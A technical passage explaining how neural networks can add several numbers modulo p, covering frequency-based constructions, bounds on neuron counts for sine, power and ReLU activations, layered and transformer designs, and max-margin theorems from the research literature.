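As with two operands, a single frequency is enough if p is prime. For four operands modulo 47, the phase average then takes 40 neurons instead of 920, and the highest score is still correct for all 4.9 million inputs. The drawback is again the small margin, which is 0.9% of the top score. Errors of 0.5% of the top score in two of the scores can therefore change the answer. With the full set of frequencies, the errors would have to be about a hundred times as large.

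Using an intermediate number of frequencies is much more efficient. If a wrong answer differs from the correct one by d, its score is lower by the sum of 1 − cos(2πζd/p) over all frequencies ζ in use. This gap is small only if ζd/p is close to a whole number for every ζ. When the frequencies are chosen at random, each additional one makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor. There are only (p−1)/2 distances to consider, so a number of frequencies proportional to log p should be enough to rule out a small gap for all of them.

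McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, turn this into a formula. If F is the number of random frequencies, the margin exceeds a share δ of the top score with probability at least ρ once

F > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a margin of about 16% of the top score and a probability of one half, this simplifies to F > ln p, so p = 47 requires four frequencies. Raising the probability to 90% requires six (own calculation). Their work concerns two operands, but the formula applies to any number of operands because the scores depend only on the sum.

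Although they present it as a theorem, the derivation is approximate. It replaces 1 − cos x by x²/2, which is accurate only for small angles, and the appendix itself describes the prediction as a heuristic. For a modulus as small as 47, the margins can simply be calculated. The table shows them for four operands and exact cancellation at each frequency (own calculation):

| Frequencies | Neurons | Margin as a share of the top score |
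|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.9% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 160 | 6.6% |
| 1, 4, 10, 17 | 160 | 51% |
| All 23 | 920 | 102% |

Four frequencies can thus give half the relative margin of the full set with about a sixth of the neurons. But neighbouring frequencies are a poor choice, because all their waves are still close to their peaks at the answers next to the correct one. Anyone writing the weights by hand can calculate the margin in advance and draw new frequencies if it is too small.

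Such a network would do badly on another common measure, the mean squared error between the scores and the one-hot vector. For centred one-hot targets, the formula of Marchetti and colleagues implies that each frequency removes an equal share of this error. With 4 of 23 frequencies, 83% of the error remains even though every answer is correct (own calculation). The exact counts in the previous table therefore matter for a network that must reproduce its targets, but not for one judged by its accuracy.

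The number of frequencies a trained two-operand network uses depends on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli up to 4,999 and found that the number grew roughly with log p in transformers and in networks with a trainable embedding layer. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs used about p/2 frequencies, but adding more hidden layers reduced this sharply. The researchers don't know what causes the difference. The five main frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found at p = 113 fit the logarithmic pattern, since the natural logarithm of 113 is 4.7.

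McCracken and colleagues leave open how many neurons each frequency requires in their ReLU networks. For power activations, the phase average gives a sufficient number. With ln p frequencies, the total is about (k+1) · 2ᵏ⁻¹ · ln p neurons, compared with 4Rₖ ln p for random phases. Both totals are proportional to ln p, so their ratio does not depend on p. The coefficients of ln p are 6 and 18 for two operands, 40 and 660 for four, and 224 and about 31,500 for six (own calculation).

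## Avoiding exponential width with other activations or more layers

The exponential neuron counts apply to networks that have one hidden layer and raise each neuron's total to the k-th power. Changing the activation or adding layers avoids this exponential growth. With a sine activation, two neurons can add any number of operands. With ReLU, the width has to grow with k, but only linearly. A network with several layers can add the operands two at a time, so it never has to multiply more than two contributions at once.

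### Two sine neurons

The networks described so far turn every operand into a cosine before adding. The activation then has to multiply these cosines to recover the cosine of the sum. Huang and Li instead store the angles in the embedding, so the first layer adds angles. This already amounts to modular addition, and the activation only has to convert the total angle into a position on the circle.

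Their network uses a shared embedding and two neurons, whose input weights for the number a are

u₁(a) = 2πa/p

u₂(a) = 2πa/p + π/(2k)

Write S for the ordinary sum of the k operands, before any reduction modulo p. The first neuron's total is 2πS/p. The second neuron's total is a quarter turn larger, because k shifts of π/(2k) add up to π/2. The sine of an angle plus a quarter turn is its cosine, so the two neurons output sin(2πS/p) and cos(2πS/p). With sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p) as the output weights, the score of a candidate answer c is

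sin(2πS/p) · sin(2πc/p) + cos(2πS/p) · cos(2πc/p) = cos(2π(S−c)/p)

This is the useful wave of Gromov's network at frequency 1, without the unwanted waves. For the operands 3, 4 and 4 modulo 5, the first neuron's total is 11 steps of 72°, or 792°, which is equivalent to 72°. The second neuron's total is 882°, equivalent to 162°. Their sines are 0.95 and 0.31. The answers 0 to 4 score 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, so the correct answer, 1, has the highest score.

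A sine neuron computes in one step what a power network has to build from many products. The shared embedding also causes no problem here, because there are no cross-terms for it to align.

The margin is 1 − cos(2π/p), as with any single frequency, and does not depend on the number of operands. Huang and Li show that it is at least 8/p². Each further frequency requires two more neurons. The frequencies 1, 4, 10 and 17, which gave a large margin for p = 47, therefore need eight neurons for any k, whereas with fourth-power activations they need 160 for four operands (own calculation).

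For p above 2, one neuron is not enough, whatever the activation. All scores would be multiples of the neuron's output, so the network could give only two answers, the one with the largest output weight when the neuron's output is positive and the one with the smallest when it is negative.

Because the shift is π/(2k), this network is designed for one value of k. If a network built for three operands receives six, the shifts add up to half a turn instead of a quarter. The second neuron then outputs −sin(2πS/p), which adds no information to the first, and the network can again give only two different answers (own calculation). Huang and Li solve this with a bias, a number that a neuron adds to its total whatever the input. Both neurons use the weights 2πa/p, and the second has a bias of π/2. This quarter turn doesn't depend on the number of operands, so the same two neurons work for every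 k.

They also give a network without a bias that almost works for every k. It has one sine neuron for each of the ⌊(p−1)/2⌋ frequencies and also uses sines as output weights. For odd p, the score is p/4 at the correct answer, −p/4 at minus the correct answer, and 0 everywhere else. When the sum is 0, every sine is zero and all answers tie, so the accuracy on random inputs is 1 − 1/p, or 97.9% for p = 47. If p is even, a sum of p/2 also produces a tie, and the accuracy is 1 − 2/p.

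### How many ReLU neurons are necessary

A ReLU neuron has no built-in period. Its output is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other, so a network has to assemble the repeating pattern of sums modulo p from straight pieces. Huang and Li prove that a ReLU network with a shared embedding can add k operands without error only if

N ≥ (k−p)/(p+2)

The proof uses a single line of inputs, in which s operands are 1 and the other k−s are 0. As s runs from 0 to k, the correct answer increases by 1 at each step, returning to 0 after p−1.

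- A neuron's total is (k−s)·u(0) + s·u(1), which is a straight line in s. Its output therefore has at most one breakpoint, where this line crosses zero. All p scores are weighted sums of the same N outputs, so together they bend in at most N places.
- Between s and s+1, the correct answer changes from some number r to the next one. The score of r minus the score of its successor has to be positive at s and negative at s+1, so it crosses zero in between.
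- A breakpoint touches at most two of the k steps, and it touches two only if it falls exactly on a whole number. At least k−2N steps are therefore free of breakpoints.
- The breakpoints divide the line into at most N+1 straight pieces. On each piece, the difference between two given scores crosses zero at most once. With p pairs of neighbouring answers, there can be no more than p(N+1) crossings.

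Every step without a breakpoint needs its own crossing, so k−2N cannot exceed p(N+1). Solving for N gives the bound.

The bound is informative only when k is larger than p. Adding a bias would not change it, because a neuron's total would still change linearly with s. The proof does rely on the shared embedding, because with separate embeddings, each operand that changes from 0 to 1 can change the total by a different amount.

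For even p, a different line of inputs gives a much stronger bound (own calculation). If s operands are p/2 and the others are 0, the correct answer alternates between 0 and p/2 as s increases from 0 to k, so the difference between the scores for these two answers must change sign at each of the k steps. A function with at most N+1 straight pieces can change sign at most N+1 times, so N must be at least k−1. For odd p, the same method with operands of 0 and 1 gives a bound of about 2k/p.

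Huang and Li also show that without a bias, no ReLU network of any width can be exact for both k₁ and k₂ operands if k₁ and k₂ differ modulo p. Multiplying every count in the input by a positive factor multiplies every neuron's total, every ReLU output and every score by the same factor, so the same answer still has the highest score. An input of k₁ ones is a positive multiple of an input of k₂ ones, so the network gives both the same answer, but the correct answers are k₁ and k₂ modulo p. For example, a network without a bias gives the same answer for three ones and four ones modulo 5. Power activations have the same problem, because multiplying every total by a positive factor multiplies every score by a power of that factor.

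A bias removes this obstacle, and a wide enough ReLU network can then handle every number of operands up to some limit. The counting argument still applies, so the limit is finite for any given width, whereas the two sine neurons work for any number of operands.

### How many ReLU neurons are sufficient

An upper bound follows from treating the problem as ordinary addition (own construction). The integer sum S of the operands lies between 0 and k(p−1), and the correct answer depends only on S. A neuron with the weights a − j/k has the total S − j, so its output is zero up to S = j and then rises in a straight line. Combining one such hinge for each j from 0 to k(p−1)−1 with one constant neuron makes it possible to choose the value of a score freely at every possible S. The constant neuron gives the number 0 and every other number the weight 1/k, so its total is always 1. All p scores share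 the same neurons and differ only in their output weights. The network thus needs

N = k(p−1) + 1

neurons and can reproduce the one-hot vector of the answer exactly.

For 1,000 operands modulo 10, this comes to 9,001 neurons, while Huang and Li's lower bound is 82.5. Both numbers grow linearly with k. The phase average for k-th powers would need more than 10³⁰⁰ neurons for the same 1,000 operands.

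Most of these hinges are unnecessary if only the highest score has to be correct. The function S modulo p is a sawtooth that rises in a straight line from 0 to p−1, drops back to 0 and starts again, so it needs only two hinges per period. If T is the height of the sawtooth, the scores can be

score(c) = 2cT − c²

This equals T² − (T−c)², so it is highest at c = T, and every other answer scores at least 1 less. In the earlier example, S is 11 and T is 1, and the answers 0 to 4 score 0, 1, 0, −3 and −8. The sawtooth never uses more than 2k neurons. For every even p, the minimum width of a ReLU network with a shared embedding therefore lies between k−1 and 2k. For 1,000 operands modulo 10, the sawtooth uses 1,801 neurons, and the range narrows from 82.5–9,001 to 999–1,801.

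This small network has two drawbacks. Its margin is 1, while its scores can be as large as (p−1)². It also depends on large numbers cancelling. At S = 9,000, the rising and falling hinges each contribute about 40 million to a sawtooth whose height never exceeds 9. 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to about 17 million, so the order in which a computer adds the contributions can affect the result.

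*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar construction for transformers that needs only one layer. The layer's attention step, which forms weighted averages over the positions of the input, computes the integer sum up to a constant factor. An ordinary block of at most 4kp ReLU neurons then looks up the sum's value modulo p. Each possible sum gets a small, flat-topped bump made of four neurons, so the lookup still works if the computed sum is slightly off. For 1,000 operands modulo 10, this takes up to 40,000 neurons. Liu and colleagues note that the number of neurons no longer depends on k if the block can include sine neurons.

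Huang and Li's own ReLU construction is far larger. The theorem that uses it requires a width of at least 64 · p · k^(k/2+2) · 4.67ᵏ, or about 366 million neurons for four operands modulo 47. For the same task, the integer-sum construction needs 185 neurons and the sawtooth needs 8 (own calculation). Their network imitates the cosine mechanism with ReLU neurons, and they needed a network whose margin they could bound relative to the size of its weights. They describe the exponential growth as an artifact of their proof.

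Exponential width therefore comes from using k-th powers to multiply k cosines in one hidden layer, and modular addition itself does not require it. Even networks with k-th powers do not always need it (own calculation). If the operands are bits with sum S, k+1 neurons that compute (S+t)ᵏ for different constants t can form any polynomial of degree k in S. Such a polynomial can take any values at the k+1 possible sums, so 11 neurons are enough for ten bits, whereas multiplying ten arbitrary numbers takes 512. For larger p, k-th powers can reproduce any table of answers with one neuron per distinct unordered input, which means 1,001 neurons for ten operands modulo 5, compared with 11,264 for the phase average. But 16 operands modulo 47 have about 270 trillion distinct inputs, so the table would need far more neurons than the phase average.

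### Adding two operands at a time

Adding layers avoids exponential width even if every neuron can only square its total. Addition is associative, so a network can add two operands, treat the result as a new operand and repeat. Marchetti and colleagues build two networks this way, and both reuse the exact two-operand network, which has 138 neurons for p = 47. We call each copy of it a module.

One of the two is a recurrent network, which reads the operands one after the other and feeds its hidden layer back into itself. It works as follows:

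1. The first two operands enter a module, and its neurons square their totals.
2. The module's output weights turn the squares into the one-hot vector of the sum so far.
3. The weights for the left operand embed this vector as if it were a new number, while the next operand enters through the weights for the right operand. The neurons square their totals again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no operands are left, and the output weights then give the final answer.

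For the operands 3, 4, 2 and 4 modulo 5, the intermediate sums are 2 and 4, and the answer is 3. Reading out a sum and embedding it again are both linear operations, so Marchetti and colleagues merge them into a single matrix that connects the hidden layer to itself. The width does not depend on the number of operands.

The output of a module is a one-hot vector with every entry lowered by the same constant, because the sum over frequencies leaves out frequency zero. This constant does not affect the next step, since the p values of a cosine weight add up to zero and the constant cancels when the weights embed the output.

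Marchetti and colleagues point out that the matrix splits into separate blocks, one for each frequency. Each frequency therefore passes from step to step independently of the others, and the network can leave most of them out. A recurrent network that uses one frequency and six squaring neurons can add any number of operands, though again with a small margin (own calculation).

The other network arranges the modules in a tree. Its first layer adds neighbouring operands in pairs, the next layer adds neighbouring results, and so on. For 3, 4, 2 and 4 modulo 5, the first layer gives 2 and 1, and the second gives 3. Marchetti and colleagues assume that k is a power of two, but padding the list with zeros handles other values. The tree needs k−1 modules, just as the recurrent network needs k−1 steps, but it finishes after log₂ k layers. For 1,000 operands, it needs 10 layers instead of 999 steps.

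For 16 operands, the tree has 8, 4, 2 and 1 modules in its four layers. Four rounds of squaring produce 16th powers, so the network can still multiply all 16 contributions, but it does so in stages and removes the unwanted terms after each one. With p = 47, the 15 modules have 2,070 neurons in total. The phase average in one hidden layer would need 17 · 2¹⁵ · 23 neurons, or about 12.8 million. The following table compares all the constructions for this case (own calculation):

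| Network | Neurons for the full one-hot vector | Neurons for a correct highest score | Layers or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th powers, phase average | 12,812,288 | 557,056 | 1 |
| Tree of squaring modules | 2,070 | 90 | 4 |
| Recurrent squaring module | 138 | 6 | 15 |
| ReLU on the integer sum | 737 | 32 | 1 |
| Sine | 46 | 2 | 1 |

The difference in the number of weights is even larger. Each neuron in the wide network has 47 input weights for each of the 16 operands and 47 output weights, so the network has about 10 billion weights for the full vector, compared with 38,502 in the recurrent network.

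None of this shows that training would find such a solution. Marchetti and colleagues call their results for deeper networks "constructive rather than dynamical" and offer only partial evidence from training. They trained recurrent networks to add pairs of numbers component by component, modulo n. The networks learned one frequency at a time, and the matrix connecting the hidden layer to itself became approximately block-diagonal, as in the construction. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how gradient training produces the frequency structure, but for two inputs, which corresponds to one module rather than a chain. A compact solution can also exist without training reaching it, as Do, Shah and colleagues found for small image-generating networks in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026).

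### Cleaning up intermediate answers

The modules of Marchetti and colleagues are exact, so they pass on no errors. Modules with random phases produce noisy scores, and each module adds its own noise to the noise it receives. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* deals with this by placing a sharp softmax between modules. A softmax multiplies each score in a list by a constant β, takes the exponential and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1.

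With β at about 100, as in that work, the softmax gives an answer whose score is 0.1 below the highest a value e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times smaller. Even if all 96 wrong answers modulo 97 scored only 0.1 below the correct one, the correct one would keep 99.6% of the total (own calculation). The next module therefore receives a nearly one-hot vector. But if noise has given a wrong answer the highest score, the next module receives a nearly one-hot vector for the wrong number.

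*Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses this design for polynomials in two variables, such as

2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³ modulo 97

A separate multiplication module of the kind described earlier computes each of the three products, and a softmax cleans up each result. A three-operand addition module with a cubic activation then adds the results, with the coefficients 2, 1 and 3 included in its input weights.

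The multiplication modules had 500 neurons each and the addition module had 2,000, several times the earlier random-phase estimates of about 80 and 470 for p = 97 (own calculation). The researchers tested three polynomials modulo 97 and the same three modulo 23, and the network was correct on every possible input in all six cases.

They report that training does not find solutions for these polynomials, either in networks with one hidden layer or in other standard architectures such as transformers. To examine where training fails, they also trained networks with 5,000 squaring neurons on half of all inputs for various polynomials. These networks always learned their training examples perfectly. Their test accuracy depended on whether the polynomial was a function of a sum in which each term contains only one variable:

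| Polynomial modulo 97 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% |
| (4x + y²)³ + xy | 2.3% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ − x² | 3.9% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y | 72% |

Training failed only partially on the last polynomial, but accuracy on it modulo 23 was just 2.6%. The trained networks had one hidden layer and the chained network has more, so the comparison is not entirely even. Still, the chained network shows that a moderately sized network can compute these polynomials, so the failures in training do not mean that a solution must be huge. The researchers suggest training the modules separately and then combining them, but they did not test this.

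### Transformers as step-by-step machines

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state with each symbol it reads. Adding operands one by one modulo p is an example, in which the state is the sum so far and there are p states. A recurrent network can follow such a machine directly, but a transformer processes all positions of its input at once and usually has far fewer layers than the input has symbols.

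Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with log₂ k layers, rounded up, can nevertheless simulate any finite automaton on k symbols. Their method resembles the tree, but it combines functions instead of states. The symbol 3 becomes the function "add 3", stored as a table that lists the next state for each current state. In the first layer, each position combines its table with the previous position's. In the next layers, it combines its table with the one two positions back, then four, then eight. After four layers, each of 16 positions has the combined effect of all symbols up to that point, so the network gives all the intermediate sums as well as the last one. The width needed to combine two tables grows with the square of the number of states, but not with k. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* likewise finds that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the maximum input length is enough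 to simulate finite automata.

Modular addition needs even fewer layers, because one layer can compute the integer sum and reduce it. Liu and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers is enough for a large class of automata, which they call solvable and break down into modular counters and simple memory units. The smallest automaton for which this does not work has 60 states and keeps track of a sequence of even permutations of five objects. No transformer with a fixed number of layers and a width polynomial in k can simulate it for long inputs, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

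Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds such shallow solutions. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks had seen at most a few million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so they could not have memorised the answers. But training was unstable, and repeated runs often gave very different results.

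The solutions were also fragile. In the training data for parity, each bit was 1 with probability one half. Accuracy dropped when the researchers changed this probability, and dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network stayed at 100% in both tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers count the ones and then look up whether the count is even, which is the integer-sum construction for p = 2. A network has to learn such a lookup separately for each count, and a sequence of 100 random bits almost always contains between 35 and 65 ones. Accuracy was indeed lower on test sequences whose number of ones was rare in training. Some attention heads in the successful networks also computed plain sums, although the researchers do not claim to have identified the whole mechanism.

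The weakness disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained transformers to output the state after each symbol and to rely mainly on the most recent positions. These networks stayed accurate on unusual counts and on longer sequences, but they had to process the input one symbol at a time, like the recurrent network.

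## Which network has the largest margin

Many sets of weights add correctly, and some don't use single-frequency waves. Morwani and colleagues describe a squaring network that stores the answer for every pair of operands, with two neurons per pair. It makes no errors, but trained networks don't look like it. One explanation is that training favours a large margin relative to the size of the weights, and that cosine networks have the largest. Morwani and colleagues proved that cosine networks have the largest margin for two operands, and Li and colleagues extended the proof to k operands.

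### Normalising the margin

A network's margin on a dataset is its smallest margin on any input. This number means little by itself because scaling up the weights increases it. Doubling every weight in a network with k-th powers multiplies every score by 2^(k+1), with k factors of two from the power and one from the output weight. A network is homogeneous of degree d if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its scores by c^d. The degree here is 3 for two operands and 5 for four.

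A fair comparison therefore has to fix the size of the weights. Both proofs measure size by the L_(2,k+1) norm, which takes three steps to compute:

1. For each neuron, add up the squares of its (k+1)p weights and take the square root. This is the neuron's length.
2. Raise every length to the power k+1 and add the results.
3. Take the (k+1)-th root of the total.

The normalised margin is the margin that remains after dividing all weights by this norm.

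Because the exponent k+1 matches the degree, doubling a neuron's length multiplies both its contribution to the scores and its contribution to the sum in step 2 by 2^(k+1). One neuron therefore produces the same scores and has the same norm as 2^(k+1) copies of half its length. For a fixed sum, the network's margin depends on how much margin each neuron produces relative to its contribution to the sum.

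Margin is linked to training through the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a softmax assigns to the correct answer. For an input with a large margin m, this loss is roughly between e^(−m) and (p−1)e^(−m). Once a network gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss further, so there is no best network unless the objective also penalises the norm. If the penalty is weak, the best network has large weights, and its loss comes almost entirely from the inputs with the smallest margin. At a given norm, a higher normalised margin then means a lower loss.

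Colin Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that the normalised margin of the best network approaches the largest possible value as the strength of the penalty approaches zero. Both proofs rely on this theorem, which holds for any norm and any homogeneous network, as long as some choice of weights gets all the training examples right.

### The two theorems

Morwani and colleagues consider squaring networks with at least 4(p−1) neurons, where p is an odd prime and the dataset contains all p² pairs. They prove that the largest possible normalised margin is

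√(2/27) / (√p · (p−1))

In any network that reaches the largest margin, each neuron has the form of Gromov's handwritten weights, with one frequency, equal amplitudes and an output phase equal to the sum of the input phases. Each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one of the network's neurons.

For k operands and k-th powers, Li and colleagues prove that the largest normalised margin is

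2 · k! / ((2k+2)^((k+1)/2) · (p−1) · p^((k−1)/2))

if the network has at least 2^(2k−2) · (p−1) neurons. Setting k = 2 gives back the earlier formula. The same two properties hold, now with k+1 cosines per neuron.

### Finding the best neuron

The smallest margin is hard to maximise because the weights determine which input is hardest and which wrong answer comes closest. Morwani and colleagues instead average over the inputs and the wrong answers. This average is never lower than the smallest margin, so its largest possible value is an upper limit on the margin. Unlike the smallest margin, the average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so maximising it only requires finding the single neuron with the highest average for its length.

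For one neuron, this average is the mean score of the correct answers minus the mean score of the wrong ones, taken over all pᵏ inputs. Only the product term contributes to it. Each cross-term lacks at least one operand, so it stays the same as that operand runs through its p values, while the correct answer takes every value once. The cross-term therefore adds equally to the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and cancels in the difference.

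The next step is to write each weight vector as a constant plus a sum of cosines, one for each frequency. This is its Fourier transform. At a given frequency ζ, let A₁ to Aₖ be the amplitudes of the input weights and B the amplitude of the output weight. Let Δ be the sum of the input phases minus the output phase. Products of waves with different frequencies average to zero, so the neuron's average margin is

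k!/2ᵏ · p/(p−1) · sum over ζ of A₁ · … · Aₖ · B · cos Δ

The factor k!/2ᵏ is the height of the useful wave from the random-phase network. Each term is largest when Δ is zero, so the phases have to add up.

It remains to choose the amplitudes for a neuron of length 1. By Plancherel's theorem, the sum of the squared weights equals p/2 times the sum of the squared amplitudes, apart from the constants, which don't help the margin. The squared amplitudes can therefore add up to at most 2/p, and two facts determine how to divide this amount:

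- Within one frequency, all k+1 amplitudes should be equal. This follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which a product of numbers with a fixed sum of squares is largest when the numbers are the same.
- The neuron should use only one frequency. If it divides its squared amplitudes evenly between two, each product shrinks by a factor of 2^((k+1)/2). The two products together then reach 71% of the original value for two operands and only 35% for four.

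The best neuron thus has k+1 cosines of the same frequency, each with amplitude √(2/((k+1)p)). Putting this amplitude into the formula gives exactly the maximum that Li and colleagues state.

### From the best neuron to the best network

However, a high average margin does not guarantee accuracy. The single neuron modulo 5 from the start, whose top score only ever went to the answer 0, has the right form and therefore the highest possible average margin. Every random-phase network with equal amplitudes also reaches this maximum, however narrow and inaccurate it is (own calculation).

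The average equals the smallest margin only if every input has the same margin and all wrong answers tie. Li and colleagues meet both conditions by using their expansion into sines and cosines, which cancels every unwanted wave, and by giving all frequencies equal weight. Up to a constant factor, the scores then form the same spike as in the two-operand network, with −1/2 at every wrong answer. Their proof has 0 instead of −1/2, but this doesn't affect the tie. The network's average margin is the highest possible and no input falls below it, so no network can have a larger margin.

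By the same argument, any other network that reaches the maximum margin can contain only best neurons and must produce the same ties. Its scores therefore spike at the correct answer and are equal for all wrong answers. This pattern contains every frequency equally, and each neuron contributes only its own frequency, so the network must include at least one neuron for every frequency.

Every frequency must also receive the same share of the budget, which is 1/23 for p = 47 (own calculation). The scores are then fully determined. They equal the one-hot vector of the sum, with 1/p subtracted from every entry, multiplied by the maximum margin. Marchetti and colleagues obtain the same function, up to scale, by minimising the squared error for centred one-hot targets. Both criteria, though different, lead to exact cancellation at all frequencies.

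### Why the maximum falls with k

For p = 47, the formula gives these values (own calculation):

| Operands | Largest normalised margin | Decrease from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ | |
| 3 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.0-fold |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5-fold |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5-fold |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8-fold |

Most of the decrease comes from multiplying more small weights together. A neuron of length 1 has (k+1)p weights, so a typical weight has a size of about 1/√((k+1)p). The score multiplies k+1 such weights, and each further operand adds a factor of 1/√p, or about 1/6.9 for p = 47.

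At norm 1, the largest margin for two operands is 84 times the largest margin for four. This doesn't mean that four operands are 84 times harder, because a trained network's norm doesn't have to be 1. At norm R, the largest margin is 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ · R³ for two operands and 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ · R⁵ for four, so four operands have the larger margin when R is above 9.2. A margin of 10 requires a norm of about 23 with two operands and about 16 with four (own calculation).

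Even these two norms are not on the same scale, because the exponent changes with k. For 920 neurons of length 1, the L_(2,3) norm is 9.7 and the L_(2,5) norm is 3.9. The largest normalised margin falls with each additional operand up to about 5.4p operands, or 255 for p = 47. Beyond that it rises, because k! outgrows the other factors (own calculation), although adding more numbers surely does not become easier.

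Networks can be compared when they have the same number of operands, modulus and norm. The next table compares four networks that add correctly modulo 47. The storing network is the one Morwani and colleagues describe, with all neurons of equal length. For four operands, it uses eight neurons per input instead of two. The cosine networks cancel all unwanted waves and divide their budget equally among their frequencies (own calculation).

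| Network | Share of the maximum, k = 2 | Share of the maximum, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines, all 23 frequencies | 100% | 100% |
| Cosines, frequencies 1, 4, 10 and 17 | 50% | 50% |
| Cosines, frequency 1 only | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Stored answers | 20% | 0.9% |

The storing network does badly because each of its neurons helps with only one input, while a cosine neuron helps with all of them. Its disadvantage grows with k, from a factor of 5 for two operands to 116 for four. On the full dataset, a preference for large margins therefore works against memorising more strongly as operands are added. But with two operands, storing the answers gives a much larger margin than using a single frequency, so the preference doesn't favour waves in general.

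### A smaller network with the same margin

The required width of 2^(2k−2) · (p−1) neurons is the size of the expansion that Li and colleagues build, which they don't claim is minimal. They write that the maximum-margin solution needs exponentially many neurons in k, but their theorem proves only that this width is enough.

The phase average of Marchetti and colleagues is also exact, but smaller. They compare its width with that of Li and colleagues' network but don't discuss its margin. Li and colleagues don't consider the phase average, so neither paper settles whether it reaches the maximum margin.

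The proof above makes it possible to check (own calculation). A network reaches the maximum if it meets three conditions:

- Every neuron has one frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its input phases. In the phase average, all operands have the phase t and the output has the phase kt, in the notation used here. Flipping signs doesn't disturb this relation.
- The k+1 cosines of each neuron have equal amplitudes. Rescaling can always ensure this, because multiplying the input weights by some factor and dividing the output weights by its k-th power leaves the scores unchanged.
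- Every input has the same margin, and all wrong answers tie. This follows from the exact cancellation and the equal use of all frequencies.

The smaller network meets all three, so it reaches the maximum margin, and a width of (k+1) · 2^(k−2) · (p−1) is enough. For two operands, this lowers the width required by Morwani and colleagues from 4(p−1) neurons to 3(p−1), or from 184 to 138 for p = 47.

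Asking whether an even smaller network can reach the maximum margin amounts to asking how small an exact network can be. A maximum-margin network has to produce the centred one-hot vector exactly, so it needs at least as many neurons as the smallest network that does so, and nobody has determined that number for general k. The maximum is still an upper limit at any width, but networks that are too narrow can't reach it.

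### How far the theorem reaches

Both theorems assume an odd prime p, but the steps above only require p to be odd (own calculation). Even moduli have an additional frequency, p/2, whose wave alternates between two values of equal size. A neuron with this frequency has an average margin 2^((k−1)/2) times that of any other neuron of the same length, which is a factor of 1.4 for two operands and 2.8 for four. The averaging argument would therefore select only such neurons, although they give all even answers the same output. A proof for even p would have to give the wrong answers unequal weights.

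The activation has to be a pure k-th power, and each operand needs its own embedding. A sine, or a polynomial such as z² + z, makes the network non-homogeneous, so the theorem of Wei and colleagues doesn't apply. ReLU networks are homogeneous of degree 2, but the calculation for the best neuron fails because ReLU doesn't expand into a product term and cross-terms. Morwani and colleagues found that trained ReLU neurons have about 90% of their power in one frequency, so the theorem seems to describe them approximately.

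The conclusion that a network must use all frequencies equally depends on the L_(2,k+1) norm, and ordinary weight decay gives a power network no such reason to do so. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of all squared weights, and under that norm a few long neurons contribute more to the scores than many short ones. If T neurons have equal lengths and the squares of all weights add up to 1, their combined contribution is proportional to T^((1−k)/2). For four operands modulo 47, the network with frequencies 1, 4, 10 and 17 has 6.8 times the normalised margin of the network with all 23, because it needs 160 neurons instead of 920. Even for two operands, its margin is 19% larger (own calculation). Morwani and colleagues chose the matching exponent because it lets them combine the best neurons in any proportion, and they point out that other exponents don't allow this.

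Both theorems also assume that the dataset contains every possible input. With only n training examples, a storing network can spend its whole budget on those, and its margin on them grows in proportion to 1/n. It exceeds the maximum for the full dataset when n is below

(p−1) · (2p)^((k−1)/2)

For p = 47, this threshold is 446 of the 2,209 pairs, or about 42,000 of the 4.9 million lists of four operands (own calculation). With fewer training examples, the cosine network with all frequencies is not the maximum-margin solution for the training data, provided that the network is wide enough to store the examples. Storing them takes 892 neurons for two operands and 335,000 for four. A network that stores the examples gives every answer a score of zero on any other input, so a larger margin on the training data would not help it generalise. Above the threshold, the cosine network has a larger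 margin than this memorising network, but that doesn't prove it has a larger margin than every other memorising network.

The theorems describe the global optimum, which gradient descent doesn't have to reach. Morwani and colleagues summarise other researchers' proofs that when the loss of a homogeneous network becomes low enough, its weights tend towards a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, even without a penalty. This direction need not give the global maximum. Infinitely wide networks of degree 2 do reach the global maximum under certain conditions, but that result doesn't cover squaring networks, which have degree 3.

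For modular addition, an exact cosine network with a single frequency and its remaining neurons set to zero is such a point (own calculation). Those neurons would have to start small to introduce another frequency, and the scores change only with the (k+1)-th power of their length. To first order, adding a frequency therefore does not increase the margin, so the network satisfies the conditions even though its normalised margin is 0.9% of the maximum for p = 47.

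Another argument applies to individual neurons and doesn't depend on reaching the global optimum. Marchetti and colleagues study networks that start from extremely small weights and minimise the squared error on all inputs. At first, the neurons hardly affect the output, and each one turns towards the direction that best matches the remaining error. It maximises, up to a constant factor, the same sum of products of amplitudes as in the margin proof, restricted to the frequencies that the network has not yet learned. The solution is again a neuron with a single frequency.

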